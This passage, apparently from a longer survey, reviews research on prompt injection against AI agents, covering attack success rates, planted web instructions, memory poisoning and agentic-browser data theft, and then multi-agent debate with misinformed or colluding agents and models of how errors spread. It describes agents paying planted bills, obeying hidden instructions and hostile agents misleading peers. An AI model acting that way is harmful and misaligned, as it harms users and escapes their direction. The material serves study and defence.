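| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |

The safeguards are detectors called probes, which inspect incoming text for hidden instructions, and a separate classifier, which blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them. Claude Cowork, the product tested, always runs the probes, so the attack success rates measured without safeguards don't apply to its users. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

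Zero successes in 1,100 attempts is a strong result, but weaker than it would be if the attempts were independent. The ten attempts in each environment have a lot in common, so the sample size is better counted as 110 environments. Even if those were a fair sample of real tasks, up to about 2.7% of environments could still be vulnerable. The red-teamers also hadn't designed their attacks to get past these safeguards.

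Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, which did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Fable 5.2 followed in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### From one attempt to many pages

If an agent obeys each hidden instruction with independent probability r, the exposure formula gives the chance that it obeys at least one of k instructions as

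1 − (1 − r)^k.

For Fable 5.1 without safeguards, r is 2.64%. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once in about 26 of the 110 environments (23.5%). Attacks actually succeeded in only 10 environments, where they worked 29% of the time.

Attack attempts aren't independent, because the same task, model and style of attack tend to produce the same outcome. VentureBeat reports a more extreme case from tests of Claude Opus 4.6, now an old model, controlling a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% after 24 attempts, but it was only 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200.

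An agent that ignores a hidden instruction on one page will therefore probably ignore a copy on the next. But dependence can also help attackers. They can learn from failed attempts to make later ones more effective, and an instruction that works on one agent will probably work on many others running the same model.

Whether or not the risks from different pages are independent, the total risk can't be greater than their sum. Suppose, with a made-up figure, that one page in a thousand contains a hidden instruction, and that an agent obeys 2.64% of those it reads. The chance of a successful attack is then at most 0.026% for a report based on ten pages and 0.53% for one based on 200. The risk to one user is small, but a million of the longer reports could include up to about 5,000 successful attacks. An attacker would also choose pages that agents are likely to read, so one in a thousand could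 be much too low for some questions.

### Public competitions and trained attackers

The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people write prompt injections against leading models. It selected 1,804 attacks from the entries, all of which had worked on several models, and used them to build a benchmark of 37 scenarios. AI developers took part, as did Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which are both government bodies. The attacks are designed to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making payments. The scenarios cover coding, using software tools and controlling a computer screen.

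| Model | At least one success in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models with their usual misuse filters but without safeguards specific to prompt injection. It tested the other developers' models through their public services, which may have included extra protection. Anthropic left out models that the competitions had targeted, since the attacks would have been tailored to them.

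A model's score also depends on which attacks the test includes. On an earlier set, according to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 system card reports results with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 rose to 4.8%. An older model answered some of the requests sent to Opus 5 in the newer test, but it was no easier to attack on this benchmark.

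An attacker that learns from practice is far more dangerous. Gray Swan's program Shade learns to write injections by trial and error against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then tests it against newer models, with 200 attempts per scenario. For the Fable 5.1 system card, it also tried a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. All the models in the table used extended reasoning.

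| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

These rates are per attempt. Even with the probes running, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 35 or more of the 40 scenarios against every model in the table. The test did not include the classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

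Anthropic regards this as a stress test, not an estimate of real risk. Shade is tested on the same scenarios it practises on, whereas real attackers usually don't know their target's set-up and risk detection if they keep trying. That argument is fair for a company's private agent but less convincing for a consumer product, because an attacker can buy the same product, practise on it in private and publish only the attack that works.

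### Do more capable models resist better?

Models have become much more resistant over time. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reproduces Anthropic's figures for an older browser test. Without safeguards, the attack success rate was 80.41% for Opus 4.6, 55.41% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.68% for Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model.

Within one generation, though, the more capable model isn't always the safer one. Sonnet 5 resisted better than the larger Opus 5 in the browser and coding tests. Opus 5 did better when the agents controlled a computer screen, where Shade succeeded in 0.18% of attempts against it and 2.25% against Sonnet 5. Small models can improve too, as Pogorelec (2026) reports for Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. Resistance probably depends on how developers train a model as well as on its general ability.

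The results for Fable 5.1 are also hard to interpret because another model often answered instead. When a filter detects a possible cybersecurity risk, it passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests. It obeyed 9.77% of the attacks it received, while Fable 5.1 obeyed none of the 369 it handled itself. Against the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 obeyed none of 2,826 attacks.

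A safeguard against one danger, users who want help with hacking, can make an agent more vulnerable to another by handing the task to a weaker model. In the browser test, older models were responsible for 21 of Fable 5.1's 29 failures. This doesn't establish that Fable 5.1 itself is almost immune, because the filter determined which requests it answered, and the attacks that got past the filter may have been milder.

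### What has turned up on live websites?

Attackers have begun publishing such instructions on the real web. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which made the news in July 2026, describes two campaigns. In the first, an attacker set up a site that posed as documentation for an invented programming library and used text invisible to human visitors to tell agents they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The attacker filled the site with search terms so that agents looking for help would find it, and ten GitHub repositories linked to similar sites.

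Zscaler, a security company, built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models in a closed environment with no real money. The agent paid when it ran on four of the models, which were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Llama. This is a demonstration on an agent that Zscaler designed to be exploitable, although the company calls the result measurable real-world impact.

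There is no clear evidence that a real agent has paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier scams. The site also showed the same payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size could have come from a person. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits.

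The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden instructions for AI models to treat it as the official site and rank it first. Zscaler asked the 26 models which sites they trusted and varied what else the models could read.

| What the models could read | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
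| The fake site and other web sources, but not the official site | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site and the official site | None |

Here another source did help, because the models could use the official site to check the hidden text's claim about which site was genuine. The other web sources didn't protect GPT-5.4, so the extra source's relevance may matter more than the number of sources. However, with only one or two failures among 26 models, the differences could be due to chance.

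### One page with several authors

An agent can read content from more strangers than the number of pages it visits, because an ordinary web page may contain frames, which are areas that other websites fill with content such as advertisements. Browsers keep these separate through the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another's content. If a user has a bank's page and a malicious page open at the same time, the malicious page can't see the account.

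An AI browser, which has an agent built in, can undo this protection because the agent may read both pages and carry text from one to the other. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven of these browsers in January and February 2026. ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet all read frames from other websites when asked about a page. An attacker could therefore hide an instruction in an advertisement to try to steal information from the page around it.

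The researchers carried out such a theft on Atlas, using websites they had built for the purpose. The other three met the preconditions, but the paper doesn't show a complete attack on them. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked what the company considered an end-to-end prompt injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner wanted to know how much damage a successful injection could do. They didn't try to write sophisticated ones because other researchers had already shown that these work.

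Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) also demonstrates data theft through AI browsers but does not name them. Neither study reports harm to real users.

### Instructions that outlast the page

Some agents save notes for later sessions, and an attacker can try to plant false information in those notes. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a hypothetical scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a page about travel disruption that contains hidden text naming a fake company as the official emergency booking service. The assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the company.

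Memory makes wide reading riskier because pages read in earlier tasks can affect later ones. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent reads 20 pages per task and each page has an independent 0.01% chance of leaving a false memory. Without lasting memory, the risk of a false memory is 0.2% per task. With lasting memory, the agent has read 1,000 pages after 50 tasks, and the chance that it has stored at least one false memory is 9.5%. A false memory may not affect the next task, but the user may no longer be able to tell where it came from.

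A July 2026 preprint by Gadgil, Alexander, Sunku and Roesner, summarised by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, found that text planted in memory files could be used to attack both current and later sessions. Its effectiveness varied with the system, the model and the attacker's goal. An earlier attack, MINJA, planted false memories through ordinary queries, without access to the memory store. In tests on three models, all now old, it planted them more than 95% of the time and achieved the attacker's goal more than 70% of the time. But according to TechRadar, later researchers pointed out that those tests were run under idealised conditions.

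Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source and a risk score, and asking the user when a new memory contradicts an old one. That would catch a fake booking service if the real one were already in the agent's memory, but it would help less if the agent had no earlier memory on the subject.

### Limiting what the agent can do

OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder reports. Some defences therefore limit what can happen when a model obeys hidden text.

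Privacy Guides' *Trail of Bits Exposes Vulnerabilities in Agentic Browsers, Compares to Cross-Site Scripting* (2026) describes a design with two models. The first receives the user's request, plans the task and can use tools. The second reads the untrusted text but has no tools. In the inbox example, the second model could still write a misleading summary, but it couldn't forward any messages. Google's CaMeL adds a check on where information goes. It labels each piece of data with its source and permits an action only if that source is compatible with the recipient. It could block internal messages from being sent to an outside address, whatever the email told the model.

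Successfully separating instructions from untrusted text reduces a hidden instruction to bad information, which other sources can contradict. But it also restricts what the agent can do. An agent can plan every step of summarising an inbox before it opens an email, but when it researches an unfamiliar subject, it has to choose its next search based on what it has just read, which lets untrusted text influence the plan again.

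AI browsers can instead limit which websites an agent reaches. Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Google's design for Chrome restricts the agent to sites related to the task, although Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how the browser decides which sites are related, or whether a malicious page could influence that decision. Claude for Chrome blocks some sensitive sites, such as banks. Firefox's AI mode is stricter. It receives a page's main text only when the user presses a button to summarise it, and it seems unable to act on websites, so it avoids most of the danger but lacks most of what people want from a browsing agent.

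These limits help least when the agent only produces a report, because the attacker may only want to change its contents. A detector for injected instructions missed the pages that Luo and colleagues used to plant a made-up measure of quality, because those pages contained no instructions. Asking the agent to verify claims worked better, but it also lost some correct recommendations when nobody was attacking. Labelling evidence with its source didn't make the reports less useful, but an attacker could get around it by spreading the planted material over several websites.

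## Do other agents correct a misled agent?

When an agent in a multi-agent debate accepts a planted claim, an agent that has read something else can correct it, but the misled agent can also pass the mistake on.

Du and colleagues introduced the usual form of debate in 2023. As Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) explain in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, each agent first answers the question alone and gives its reasoning. In the next round, each agent gets the question with its own answer and the others' answers and reasoning, then answers again. After two or more rounds, the majority's answer becomes the group's. If one of three shopping agents has read the fake Apollo-9 review, in the second round it sees that the other two recommend a real bracelet, and they see its argument for Apollo-9.

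In early experiments, debate improved arithmetic, strategic reasoning and truthfulness. Some later work suggests that it also helps against attacks. In *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026), an adversarial attack reduced the accuracy of single agents and of votes among repeated answers to around 20% or lower, while the accuracy of full debate fell from 62.2% to 54.5%.

However, a debate ends in a vote, and a vote among several answers is often more accurate than a single answer even if the agents never communicate. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites earlier work in which debate was no more accurate than independent answering when both combined their answers in the same way. If an attack reaches only one debater, the others can also outvote that debater without changing its answer. Researchers therefore have to separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the vote to find out whether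 agents correct one another.

### Does discussion add anything to a vote?

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a short false passage to one, two or all three copies of a model. They then either let the copies debate or took a vote among three separate answers. The same number of copies read the passage in both cases, so the vote is a baseline for measuring the effect of debate. No copy was trying to deceive the others.

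The passages came from MINT, a dataset the researchers built from questions about common sense, moral judgment and facts that take several steps to work out. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and gpt-oss-120b. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant text usually changed it by no more than six points.

| Agents that read the false passage | Accuracy of debate compared with a vote |
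|---|---|
| None | Almost never a clear difference |
| One of three | Never significantly better, and 7 to 12 points worse on moral judgment |
| Two or three of three | Up to 24 points better, but not for every model and task |

When only one of the three agents has read the misleading passage, the other two can outvote it, but a debate gives it a chance to change their minds first. When most of the agents have read it, a vote will probably go wrong, so debate can help more by making them reconsider. GLM and gpt-oss did better with debate than with a vote on all three tasks. Llama did better with debate on moral judgment, and on the factual questions when all three copies had read the passage, but on common sense it did 7 points worse than with a vote.

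Agents that have all read the same false passage can still correct one another, because they don't all believe it. When one agent in a debate was misinformed, it gave the intended wrong answer in the first round only 30% to 64% of the time. True information spread somewhat better than false information. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage caused 25% to 28% of the corresponding loss. The difference was smaller on the factual questions, where it disappeared for GLM.

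But debate only partly undid the damage. Three misinformed debaters still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't read the passage. Debate also used more tokens (the units of text that models process), at 10,000 to 50,000 per question compared with 900 to 4,800 for the vote.

The debates used only passages that two other models had judged to support the wrong answer. On common sense and moral judgment, these passages harmed a single agent three to seven times as much as the other passages did, so ordinary false pages may do less damage.

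### How does the wrong answer spread?

Becker and colleagues found that when agents disagreed with the misinformed agent, they were no more likely to adopt its answer than that of any other peer they disagreed with. But the misinformed agent disagreed with a given peer 50% to 93% of the time, compared with 7% to 39% for the other agents, so it had many more chances to change a peer's mind.

Speaking order also mattered. Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last in each round, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. Similarly, the research agents adopted more false conclusions when they found the false documents just before writing their reports. The last speaker had even more influence in a version of the debate that used its final answer as the group's. With one misinformed agent, voting was then safer than using the last speaker's answer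 on moral judgment for all three models.

The other agents rarely corrected the misinformed ones. In debates among five agents on the common-sense questions, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. The group could still reach the right answer by outvoting them, but this protects a user only if the system acts on the group's answer. If each agent then does its own part of a task, the misled ones may still act on the false claim.

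### An honest or hostile outsider

The agents in these debates were copies of one model, and such copies tend to share weaknesses. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent from another model family helps. They first had three copies of Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, debate 262 hard maths problems over five rounds. Then they replaced one copy with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which either answered honestly or argued confidently for a wrong answer chosen in advance.

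A change of answer counted as harmful if the new answer was wrong, even if the old one was also wrong. The table shows what the remaining Llama agents did after first reading the other answers, and how accurate they were at the end.

| Third agent | Answers changed | Share of changes that were harmful | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 12.3% | 89.1% | 41.8% |
| Honest gpt-oss | 42.2% | 35.2% | 71.1% |
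| Hostile gpt-oss | 44.2% | 90.0% | 21.8% |

The Llama agents began with about 44% accuracy in all three groups. Discussion among copies lowered it slightly, the honest outsider raised it by 27 percentage points, and the hostile outsider halved it.

The experiment can't tell us whether the outsider helped because it was a different model or because it was a more able one. gpt-oss is newer and better at maths than Llama 3.1, and a stronger model from the same family as Llama 3.1 might have helped just as much. With GPT-4.1 agents, which were initially right about 76% of the time, the honest outsider raised final accuracy only from 74.8% to 81.4%.

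A different, weaker model can also make a group less accurate without being hostile. Wynn and colleagues ran debates among three small models that are now old. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B and one of the weaker Mistral 7B scored 51.8% on the MMLU knowledge test by voting on their initial answers, but 43.6% after debating.

### When is a new agent worth the risk?

A user often can't tell whether a new agent is honest. Let q be the chance that it is hostile. With the final accuracies above, replacing one Llama with an outsider gives the remaining agents an expected accuracy of

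71.1(1 − q) + 21.8q.

This is better than the original 41.8% as long as

q < (71.1 − 41.8) / (71.1 − 21.8) = 29.3 / 49.3,

or about 59%. Nilayam and colleagues do the same calculation with the share of changes that were harmful. The honest outsider lowered that share by 53.9 points and the hostile one raised it by 0.9, so the break-even chance is 53.9 / 54.8, or about 98%. By that measure, the outsider is worth adding even if it is almost certainly hostile, which can't be right for anyone who cares about the answers.

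The share of changes that were harmful is a misleading measure because it was already 89% among the three Llamas, so a hostile outside agent could raise it by at most 11 points. It also ignores the number of changes. In every 100 chances to revise, the Llamas made about 12 changes, 11 of them harmful. With the hostile agent, they made about 44 changes, 40 of them harmful. The share stayed at about 90%, but the number of harmful changes more than tripled. The measure also covers only the first revision, and accuracy fell from 34.2% after that revision to 21.8% by the end.

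The two measures differ on which groups can best tolerate an outsider. In the third group below, copies of a Llama model with about one billion parameters solve school maths problems, and a small Gemma model is the outsider. The accuracy thresholds come from the study's final scores.

| Original agents | Break-even chance by harmful changes | Break-even chance by final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98% | 59% |
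| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 96% |
| Small Llama | 76% | 34% |

The hostile outsider lowered GPT-4.1's score by only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance, so GPT-4.1 has the highest threshold when measured by accuracy. A hostile outsider lowered the small Llama agents' scores by about twice as much as an honest one raised them.

An outsider can be too risky even when its chance of hostility is below the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, a 50% chance gives an expected accuracy of 46.5%, slightly better than having no outsider, but when the outsider is hostile, accuracy is only 21.8%. If a user weighs losing a correct answer twice as heavily as gaining one, the threshold falls from 59% to 42%.

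### What if a debater is already hostile?

An honest agent that runs on a different model may be more useful in a group that already has a hostile member. Nilayam and colleagues made one of three Llama agents argue for wrong answers, then replaced one of the two honest Llamas with an honest gpt-oss. They counted how often at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer on problems that every honest agent had initially solved.

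| Agents and task | All honest, same model | One hostile, same model | One hostile, plus an honest outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard maths | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard maths | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science problems | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The fall from 31% to 6% doesn't show how well the outsider, gpt-oss, protected the remaining Llama, because gpt-oss is itself one of the two honest agents being scored. The rate would fall if gpt-oss kept its own answers, even if it had no influence on the Llama. The earlier comparison excluded the outsider from the score, so it is better evidence that an honest outsider helps the agents around it.

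The quality of the hostile agent's argument made little difference. With GPT-4.1, Nilayam and colleagues tried four levels of argument, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, and found no consistent trend. But a false derivation in maths is fairly easy to check, so a good argument may matter more on other subjects. Wynn and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment on factual questions in which a model acting as judge often preferred a confident, emotional falsehood to a calmly stated truth.

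Newer models are much harder for adversarial agents to mislead. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which one adversary in a three-agent debate cut accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 points. In *MADBench*'s own test, three of five agents colluded on the same wrong answer. When all the agents ran on GPT-4o, the group got wrong 28.3% of the questions it had answered correctly without an attack, compared with 6.9% for GPT-5 and 3.3% for GPT-6 Astra. These percentages imply only about 50 to 60 questions per model, so the 3.3% is probably two questions.

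Three colluding agents out of five usually failed here because another model made the final decision after reading every agent's answer, reasoning and evidence. They would always have won a majority vote. When the three hostile GPT-4o agents each chose a wrong answer independently, the loss was only 11.3%.

At most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one, so the colluders mostly succeeded by influencing the final decision. In one example, the two honest agents correctly answered "Avatar", then changed their answers to "inconclusive" and "ambiguous", and the deciding model accepted the colluders' answer. A count of switches to wrong answers might miss agents that abandon the right answer in this way.

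Liu and colleagues also planted false documents in the databases of three of the five debating agents. The attack succeeded 74% as often as it did against a single agent. However, the single agent always had a poisoned database, while two of the debaters had clean ones. The study didn't compare the debate with a vote among agents that had the same mix of poisoned and clean databases, so the improvement could come entirely from including agents with clean databases, not from the debate.

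Debate was less helpful when the attacker wanted the agents to take an action. In one task, the user asked the agents only to change an address, but text planted in a shared file led them to a bill that contained an instruction to pay it. An agent working alone read the bill and didn't pay. In the debate, two of the five agents at first recommended paying, the other three later agreed, and the system sent $98.70.

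Debate made attacks more damaging or more costly in 11 of 12 comparisons on tasks of this kind. Part of the increase comes from having more agents, since an unauthorised action by any of them counts. But the payment shows that discussion can also spread a bad decision that most agents had not made on their own.

### Do debaters just go along with the majority?

A model may change its answer simply because someone asks it again, so not every change in a debate shows conformity. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the changes a model makes after reconsidering alone, after seeing other agents' answers, and after also seeing their reasoning.

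In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) also compared debate with a control in which agents reconsidered alone. They tested three small open models on questions about knowledge, values and safety. After three rounds, debate was at most 1.2 points more accurate than a vote on the initial answers. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often after debating than after reconsidering alone.

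Among groups that disagreed at first, 94% to 99% were unanimous after a longer debate of 12 rounds, compared with about 36% when members reconsidered alone. By the formula Kohli used for panels of judges, three debaters then counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, so their agreement gives a user hardly more evidence than one answer.

When a group split two to one and later became unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. This may explain why debate adds so little to a vote.

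Agents also often decided before they had worked through the arguments. Batra and colleagues made agents choose an answer right after reading the other agents' answers, before writing any reasoning. Among agents that later changed their answer in the debate, 49% to 65% already chose the new one at this point, compared with 13% to 35% of agents that changed their answer while reconsidering alone. The reasoning in a debate transcript may therefore often justify a decision the model has already made. The arguments an agent reads still matter, however. In one of the models, they shifted the agent's preference about twice as much as the answers alone did.

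An agent that yields to a majority may not have completely changed its view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that such agents can still represent the premise of their original answer in their internal activity. Strengthening this representation restored the original answer in two Qwen models, but not in a Gemma model.

An agent with the right answer can give it up when another agent disagrees. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studied debates between two agents in which one started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. On common-sense questions, 80% to 86% of these debates ended without agreement on the right answer. That figure includes some debates in which the agents still disagreed at the end, so the wrong answer won less often than that.

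Across the set-ups tested, agents that abandoned right answers more often also got higher scores for echoing others, with a correlation of 0.90. But a model assigned those scores from the transcripts, and an agent that drops its own answer for a peer's is bound to look like it is echoing that peer.

The latest models may conform less. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models, including the GPT-5.6 family, debate 50 opinion questions. The agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly and 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Even so, their final choice matched their first in 92% to 97% of comparisons. The questions had no right answers, so the study doesn't show whether the same agents would accept a valid correction.

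### Can warnings and debate rules help?

The easiest remedy is to warn the agents. Becker and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt saying that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points when the agents voted and 28 points when the last speaker's answer was taken as the group's. When only one agent was misinformed, the warning raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points, but only where the other two weren't already outvoting it.

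The warning caused no statistically clear drop in scores when the passage was true or absent, though the tests could have missed a drop of a few points. Similar prompts made web agents less useful in other experiments, but agents have less opportunity to be overly cautious on benchmark questions with a fixed answer.

The researchers had another agent list unsupported claims just before the vote. This changed 2% to 25% of the group's final answers but never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on moral judgment by 7 to 8 points for two of the models. The researchers suggest that this agent spoke too late, after the others had already stated their solutions. In Wynn and colleagues' tests, telling agents that only correct answers would earn a reward didn't help either, and it often made them more likely to abandon right answers.

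Other remedies are meant to preserve disagreement. Yao and colleagues instructed some agents to seek agreement and others to disagree. The best combinations usually included both kinds of agent, but the gains were small. For two copies of Qwen3 32B, accuracy on common-sense questions ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9% across all combinations.

Controlling which agents debate each other looks more promising. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tested one such method, DEAR, with Qwen3-8B. On school maths problems, agents that were right but outnumbered gave in to a wrong majority 12.5% of the time, down from 43.3% in ordinary debate. Agents that were wrong and outnumbered accepted the right answer 84.2% of the time, up from 65.2%. DEAR made agents both more resistant and more open to correction, which training a model to hold firm often fails to do. Accuracy hardly changed on these easy problems,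 but it rose from 68.8% to 80.8% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual debate rules give agents the wrong goal. If each debater's only goal is to win, its message may reveal nothing about the truth, because the debater would argue just as hard for a falsehood. If the debaters' only goal is to agree, they drop disagreements that could have exposed a mistake.

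Their alternative asks two debaters to add missing evidence, concede points the other gets right, and look for weaknesses in their own claims. Software checks that their quotations match the source word for word, and a judge reads the result. The two debate only if they initially disagree.

The agents looked for errors in another model's work and were scored out of 100, with extra weight for catching every error. Pairs following the collaborative rules scored 12 to 37 points higher than pairs in competitive debate, but only 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than pairs in consensus-seeking debate. When the two agents were similarly capable, the collaborative pairs also scored 2.1 to 2.6 points higher than the better agent working alone. A much weaker partner reduced this gain.

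Neither debater in the error-finding tests was trying to deceive the other. A hostile agent could ignore the request to collaborate. The quotation check would catch invented quotations but would pass an accurate quotation from a planted page.

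## How do errors spread between agents?

In a debate, all the agents work on the same question and can compare answers. Many multi-agent systems instead divide the work, so that one agent's output becomes another's input. For example, a search agent may send notes to an analyst, which sends a comparison to a writer. Suppose the search agent notes that one reviewer praises the battery life of the fictional Apollo-9. The analyst may write that Apollo-9 has the longest battery life, and the writer may put that in a table. The writer can't see that the claim came from a single web page, and usually has no other answer to compare it with. If two analysts use the same note, the writer receives what look like two independent reports.

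### A model of contagion

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the mathematics of epidemics to describe how errors spread between agents. They follow one false claim through a group of agents and count an agent as having adopted it if its output states or depends on the claim.

The model has three parts. The adoption probability β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim in a given round from one other agent whose output it reads. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it in a given round. The connection matrix A records which agents read which, with a 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and a 0 if it doesn't. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, then

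sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product runs over the agents that i reads. The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that adopts it now, because at least one of its sources passed it on. The part in square brackets is the exposure formula again, with other agents in place of web pages.

While few agents hold the claim, the chances of catching it from different sources nearly add up. Adoption then multiplies each round by about

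1 − δ + βρ(A),

where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the matrix, its largest eigenvalue in absolute size. It measures how many readers a claim finds per round once it is circulating. In a fully connected group it is the number of agents minus one. The claim spreads at first if this factor is above 1, which means that βρ(A) is greater than δ.

For a fully connected group of five agents, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. If the same values hold for a group of six, where ρ is 5, βρ is 1.85, or 74 times δ. The expected number of agents holding the claim in the model then rises from one to 2.8 after one round, 4.8 after two and 5.7 after three. For the claim to die out, β would have to be below 0.005.

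### Where the threshold fails

These estimates come from agents repeating a random codeword, which they have no reason to dispute, so β here measures copying more than persuasion. Xie and colleagues also fitted two parameters to only four data points per layout, each an average of 20 trials. When they fitted the model to real attacks, β was 0.27 and 0.36 in the two fully connected systems, so the codeword was not badly misleading. But the model fit the attacks less closely, with a typical error of about 17 percentage points in the share of agents affected.

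A one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it, is a harder test for the threshold. No message can return to an agent that sent it, so ρ is zero and the threshold predicts no growth for any β. Yet in a chain of five agents, the codeword reached 92% of agents by the fifth round.

The criterion fails here because it describes what happens over many rounds, while a workflow ends after a few. With the chain's fitted β of 0.92, the codeword would survive all four handoffs 72% of the time (0.92⁴), even if each agent had only one chance to pass it on. The last agent in this kind of workflow writes the answer, so an attacker only needs the codeword to reach that agent once.

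The criterion can also signal danger when little spreads. With Xie and colleagues' defence running, the fitted δ was zero, so any positive β was above the threshold in a group with loops, but the claim reached only 4% to 18% of the agents. The researchers call the criterion a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk, which seems right. For a short workflow, the number of handoffs and the chance that a claim survives each one are more informative.

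### Following an error step by step

A benchmark from November 2026 takes roughly that approach. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, treat each call to an agent as a separate step, in the order in which the calls ran. An error can't travel back to an earlier step, so every workflow, even a debate, becomes a set of one-way paths. If the matrix W records how strongly a change in one step's output changes the output of the next, the total effect of an error is its direct effect multiplied by

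I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ,

where Wᵏ covers the paths with k handoffs and L is the length of the longest path. If, to take a made-up figure, each handoff in a chain preserves 80% of a change, then 51% of it remains after three handoffs.

To estimate W, the researchers ran each question with and without an injected error and had another model score how much every input and output changed. They then predicted the change in the final output for new questions. The correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of set-ups averaged 0.84 across three Qwen models, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the change in the final output directly from the initial error. The method is better at ranking set-ups than at predicting the size of the effect. Across the benchmark's ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and in some areas the predicted sizes were far off.

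The method can also help identify which agent to repair. When the researchers disabled one agent's role prompt and could restore only one prompt, using their model to choose the agent raised accuracy from 17% to about 31%, close to the intact system's 32%. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most worked less well, because that agent may only have been repeating an error it received from another agent.

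An attacker's success depends heavily on whether the error enters through one agent or through something all the agents read. Yu and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA with six workflows, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy.

| Who received the false information | Average fall in accuracy, by model |
|---|---|
| One agent | About 2 to 4 points |
| Every agent that reads the shared input | 16 to 27 points |

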